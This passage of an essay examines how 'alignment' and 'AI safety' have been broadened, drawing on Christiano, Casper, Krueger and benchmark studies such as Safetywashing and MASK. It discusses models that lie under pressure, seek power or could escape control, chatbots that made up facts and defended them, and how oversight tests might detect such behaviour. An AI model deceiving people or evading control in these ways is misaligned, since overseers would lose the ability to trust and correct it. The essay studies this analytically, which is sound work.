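2. Existing systems already fail at this. ChatGPT made up facts and then defended them, and chatbots said offensive things that the companies behind them would rather they had not said.
3. Researchers can therefore practise on existing systems, and what they learn may help to prevent an AI takeover.
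4. Companies also use alignment techniques to make chatbots extremely cautious and inoffensive, and people may hold these chatbots up as the field's great successes.
5. Anyone who finds such chatbots annoying may come to think that alignment means making AI inoffensive.
6. That could undermine efforts to stop AI from killing everyone.

The definition in step 1 is narrower than the InstructGPT paper's, which included avoiding bias. Under the step 1 definition, a hiring tool that favours men because its designers wanted it to would count as aligned.

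Christiano wanted people to judge alignment techniques separately from what companies do with them. If researchers solved alignment, one developer could let its system write sexual content, another could forbid it, and legislators could restrict both. He had opinions about such choices but didn't consider them his business as an alignment researcher, with one exception: he thought nobody should deploy a system with a significant risk of killing everyone. He feared that "a vague public conflation between AI alignment and corporate policies" would make that harder to prevent.

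He was writing about chatbots, not hiring tools. But IBM's explainer lists both a sexist hiring tool and the end of life on earth as risks of misalignment, which makes step 5 easier for a reader who already dislikes diversity programmes.

### Did the backlash come?

One reader replied that the backlash had already begun. Stability AI had retrained its image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.0, on data without sexual images, and angry users were starting to train their own models. Filtering data isn't really an alignment technique, so these users were objecting to caution more than to alignment. Another reader complained that "alignment" had quietly come to mean forcing AI to express the correct politics, the association Christiano feared.

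A third reader expected no backlash as long as customers could choose between different systems. Christiano doubted this, because people get worked up about things that hardly affect them. He compared it to having unusual taste in houses, where you may find one you like and still be unhappy about how ugly the others are.

By March 2024, the worry had spread to Washington. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reported on a panel discussion at a federal advisory committee, where one attendee was concerned that conservatives would come to see "AI safety" as another name for "woke AI". Google's Gemini model had recently depicted America's founding fathers as Black, which added to the concern. Trump signed his order against "woke" AI the following year.

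David Krueger, a founding research director of the British government's AI institute, thinks the association did take hold. According to Krueger, in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, the Trump administration and technology companies have used it to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He thinks this was easier because racial and gender bias had been major targets of early alignment work on language models. (He adds that later studies found models biased against conservatives, which made bias a concern for both parties.)

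Christiano was right about steps 4 and 5, but the backlash was against a different word. A researcher recently described their work to Krueger as alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff", and Krueger remarks that five years earlier the terms might have been reversed. Step 6 is also doubtful. Krueger isn't sure how well the attack has worked and doesn't think it has poisoned the discussion too badly, and Britain kept funding research on control. It is also hard to tell how much inoffensive chatbots contributed to American officials' hostility to safety work.

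### Casper's reply

Casper, who later criticised people for confusing alignment with safety, wrote that he did not disagree with Christiano about the backlash. He objected to the idea that work on existential safety is separate from work on present systems, though he admitted that Christiano didn't hold that idea either.

Casper thought that harms short of extinction matter for their own sake, just as health and poverty do. He also found it hard to imagine anyone making today's AI go well without producing something useful for more dangerous systems:

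| Present problem | What solving it would produce |
| --- | --- |
| Self-driving cars | Methods for reliability and for handling unfamiliar situations |
| Recommendation engines | Ways to tell what people truly want from what they seem to want |
| AI weapons | National and international law against deadly uses |
| Discriminatory AI and misuse of image generators | Legal definitions of harm and ways to obtain a remedy |

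The last row is the most relevant to hiring. Casper hoped that laws and bureaucracy created to address discriminatory AI would later help screen riskier systems. The European Union's AI Act is modest evidence for this, since it covers both hiring products and the most advanced models, though with separate duties for each.

His remaining reason was political. He thought catastrophic-risk researchers had attracted unnecessary critics, many of whom worked on present harms and should have been allies. He called it "overwhelmingly clear" that neglecting work on present harms caused more backlash than inoffensive chatbots did. His evidence was much weaker than that claim, consisting of some bad press and several conversations with people who felt the community had dismissed them.

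The events of 2025 weaken Casper's argument here, because better relations with fairness researchers would hardly have won over American officials who disliked fairness work too. One commenter had recommended instead that people worried about extinction keep their distance from bias researchers, whom many AI developers regarded as "annoying scolds". That might not have worked either, because Vice President Vance's complaint about safety had little to do with bias.

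Christiano replied in the comments that he agreed with most of this and that some present applications might deserve to be top priorities, but he still wanted to be clear about what he was doing. He had been writing about a way to detect anomalies inside a model, and readers who thought it was meant to prevent car crashes would find many of his technical decisions bizarre. Others might support his work because of the same misunderstanding, and he thought it somewhat dishonest to benefit from that.

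Casper replied that a tool good enough to find hidden, dangerous faults should also find ordinary ones. Another commenter countered that a lie detector for AI would do little to make a self-driving car safer, because the car isn't secretly able to drive safely and choosing not to. Amazon's recruiting tool likewise had no intentions to conceal, so a lie detector would have found nothing wrong with it.

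### What a bias audit leaves untested

A company that has tested its hiring tool for bias may wrongly conclude that it has its AI under control. No known study has looked for this mistake, but a reader of Grunitz's article could easily make it.

The closest published objection comes from Krueger, in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, though he discusses AI developers' claims about their models and doesn't mention bias audits. He separates whether a system is aligned from whether anyone can tell. He calls the second question the assurance problem and thinks it may be much harder. When a developer says "our AI is very aligned", listeners may assume that somebody has checked, but Krueger thinks the developer usually means only that the system seems aligned.

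Krueger describes several similar mistakes. People confuse a tool that behaves as intended with an agent whose values are good enough to trust it with real power. They assume that today's techniques will work on a superintelligence, or that solving alignment would be enough to prevent disaster. He notes that all of these make the situation look better than it is.

When a reader asked Christiano how he would judge whether GPT-4 carried a significant risk of killing everyone, he said he would first test whether it could take over if it tried, and then consider whether its training might lead it to try. If both seemed plausible, he would expect the developer to explain which experiments showed that it wouldn't take over, and how likely those experiments were to catch the danger. He thought GPT-4 was not capable enough to do so.

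A bias audit does not test whether people could lose control of an AI system. It is the right test for a firm that only uses AI to rank résumés. But when a company develops advanced models or gives capable agents a lot of access, false reassurance from a bias audit is dangerous.

### Safetywashing

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found a measurable version of the same problem. Most of them work at the Center for AI Safety, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks. They suspected that many safety benchmarks, the standard tests used to score models, actually measured how capable a model was. If so, a company could raise its "safety" scores by training a larger model and then announce progress on safety, which they called safetywashing.

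They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and put all the tests on a common scale. They then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. A model's capability score is

*C* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

where each *z* is the model's standardised score on one test and each *w* is that test's weight. This single number captured about 71% of the variation between the models. Finally, they compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

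| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment with people's preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Alignment with people's preferences | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
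| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability, including the two alignment benchmarks but none of the three bias benchmarks in the table. A company that reports a better alignment score may therefore just have a more capable model, and the score is weak evidence of whether the model discriminates.

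Two other bias benchmarks did correlate with capability, at about 0.76. One consists of BBQ questions that give enough information to answer correctly, which BBQ's makers included to check comprehension. Google DeepMind reported results on it as a measure of safety anyway.

None of the benchmarks tested whether people could stop a model. The closest was a set of text adventure games that measured how much power a model sought. More capable models tended to do worse on it (correlation of −0.46).

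The line between high and low correlations is rough. Ren and colleagues set the limit for "low" at 0.40, but with only 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. They also point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A test could be unrelated to capability because it measures bias well or because it measures very little.

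Some catastrophic-risk researchers blamed public relations for some safetywashing, especially where companies face public pressure or regulators. They also blamed their own field, saying that researchers describe ordinary work as safety work to attract grants, and that people accept a paper as safety research because a well-known safety researcher wrote it.

Later studies have continued to separate qualities that a single score combines. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes honesty, whether a model's statements match its beliefs under pressure to lie, from accuracy, whether those beliefs are true. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). *Frontier Lag* (2026) used the approach of *Safetywashing* to audit academic claims about what AI can do.

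Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether one safety benchmark for AI agents could stand in for another. Three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored best at not carrying out harmful tasks but worst at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless, which it did only 4% of the time. Wang and colleagues had earlier found an apparent trade-off between these two abilities in seven models (correlation −0.64), but it disappeared with all 18 (0.02).

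They also found that a model could do well on one benchmark without telling safe from unsafe behaviour at all. The benchmark shows a model records of what agents did, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every one and is right 52.7% of the time, so

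F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

That beats five of the 21 real models with usable results. If one test of agent safety can't replace another, a bias audit is an even worse substitute for a test of control.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives reason to doubt that a better benchmark would solve this, because safety depends on users and circumstances as well as on the model. GPT-5 could count as less safe than GPT-2 simply because its knowledge could help someone design a weapon. Fairness researchers have argued for years that nobody can judge a system apart from the people around it, so fairness and catastrophic-risk researchers largely agree here.

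### A succession of names

According to Krueger, people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015, partly to gain respectability, because it also covered work like preventing self-driving cars from crashing. That worked to some extent, and researchers with other interests began to use the term too. To counter this dilution, people popularised the term "AI existential safety". Yarin Gal, Krueger's fellow research director at the British institute, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an AI existential safety researcher.

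The meaning of "alignment" changed similarly. It first meant keeping a superintelligence from going rogue, and after GPT-3 it came to mean getting a chatbot to do what people want. *Don't call it AI alignment* quotes Rob Bensinger, who preferred "AGI existential safety" as the least ambiguous popular name for the whole project.

The bluntest replacement for "AI safety" is "AI notkilleveryoneism". Forum users say Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), campaigned for it because he thought academics had taken over "AI safety" for more fundable subjects. By March 2023, MIRI's website had a post about an "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment)" problem (MIRI, 2023). MIRI probably added "alignment" in brackets because readers still needed the old word. The new term never became widely used.

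Yudkowsky told Albergotti that he wanted different names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for making bank loans fair, since "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks". He also suspected that bias researchers had broadened the terms on purpose, to stop work on extinction. But according to Krueger's history, catastrophic-risk researchers had themselves broadened "safety" when it suited them, so his suspicion is hard to believe as a full explanation. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on the AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that the term had always been broad and that the British had tried to narrow it.

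Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute advised people to say "deepfakes" when they mean deepfakes. PwC's list of risks includes malevolent AI, but it comes closer to that standard than an explainer that puts everything under "misaligned".

Even the term "the control problem" is less exact than it sounds. A forum commenter in *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* says that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* defines it by harm to a project's interests. Read literally, that definition could include a lawsuit over a hiring tool. The commenter argues that the context rules out gender bias, and this seems right. But the commenter also concedes that "alignment" has probably never referred only to extinction.

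### Each side's lost problem

Yudkowsky expected "ethical" discussion of advanced AI to be a "cheap, easy, attention-grabbing distraction from technical issues", according to *Yudkowsky on AGI ethics*. He meant talk about ethics in general, not research on bias. Fairness researchers make nearly the reverse complaint, that talk of an apocalypse distracts people from discrimination, and both sides fear that the easier subject will crowd out the more important one.

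Which problem gets neglected seems to depend on the source. Large companies write about discrimination and hardly mention loss of control, while British and European officials kept loss of control on their lists and moved bias elsewhere. A loss-of-control researcher who reads mainly company reports and a bias researcher who reads mainly government documents could each have good reason to feel neglected.

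The two sides disagree more deeply about who should control AI. One commenter told Christiano that AI which does what its designers want could give a few companies or governments unprecedented power, and that people could reasonably oppose alignment research for this reason. Many fairness researchers would sympathise. Christiano answered that people who dislike what AI is used for should oppose those uses, or AI development itself, rather than hope that nobody will be able to control it.

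A writer for the technology magazine Reboot suspects that neither problem is getting solved. The writer sees "alignment" research as poorly equipped to deal with the suffering AI might cause, and as mostly a way of building "a product that people will pay for". Ren and colleagues' figures partly support this, because the models that scored well on benchmarks called "alignment" were mainly those that were more capable and that users preferred.
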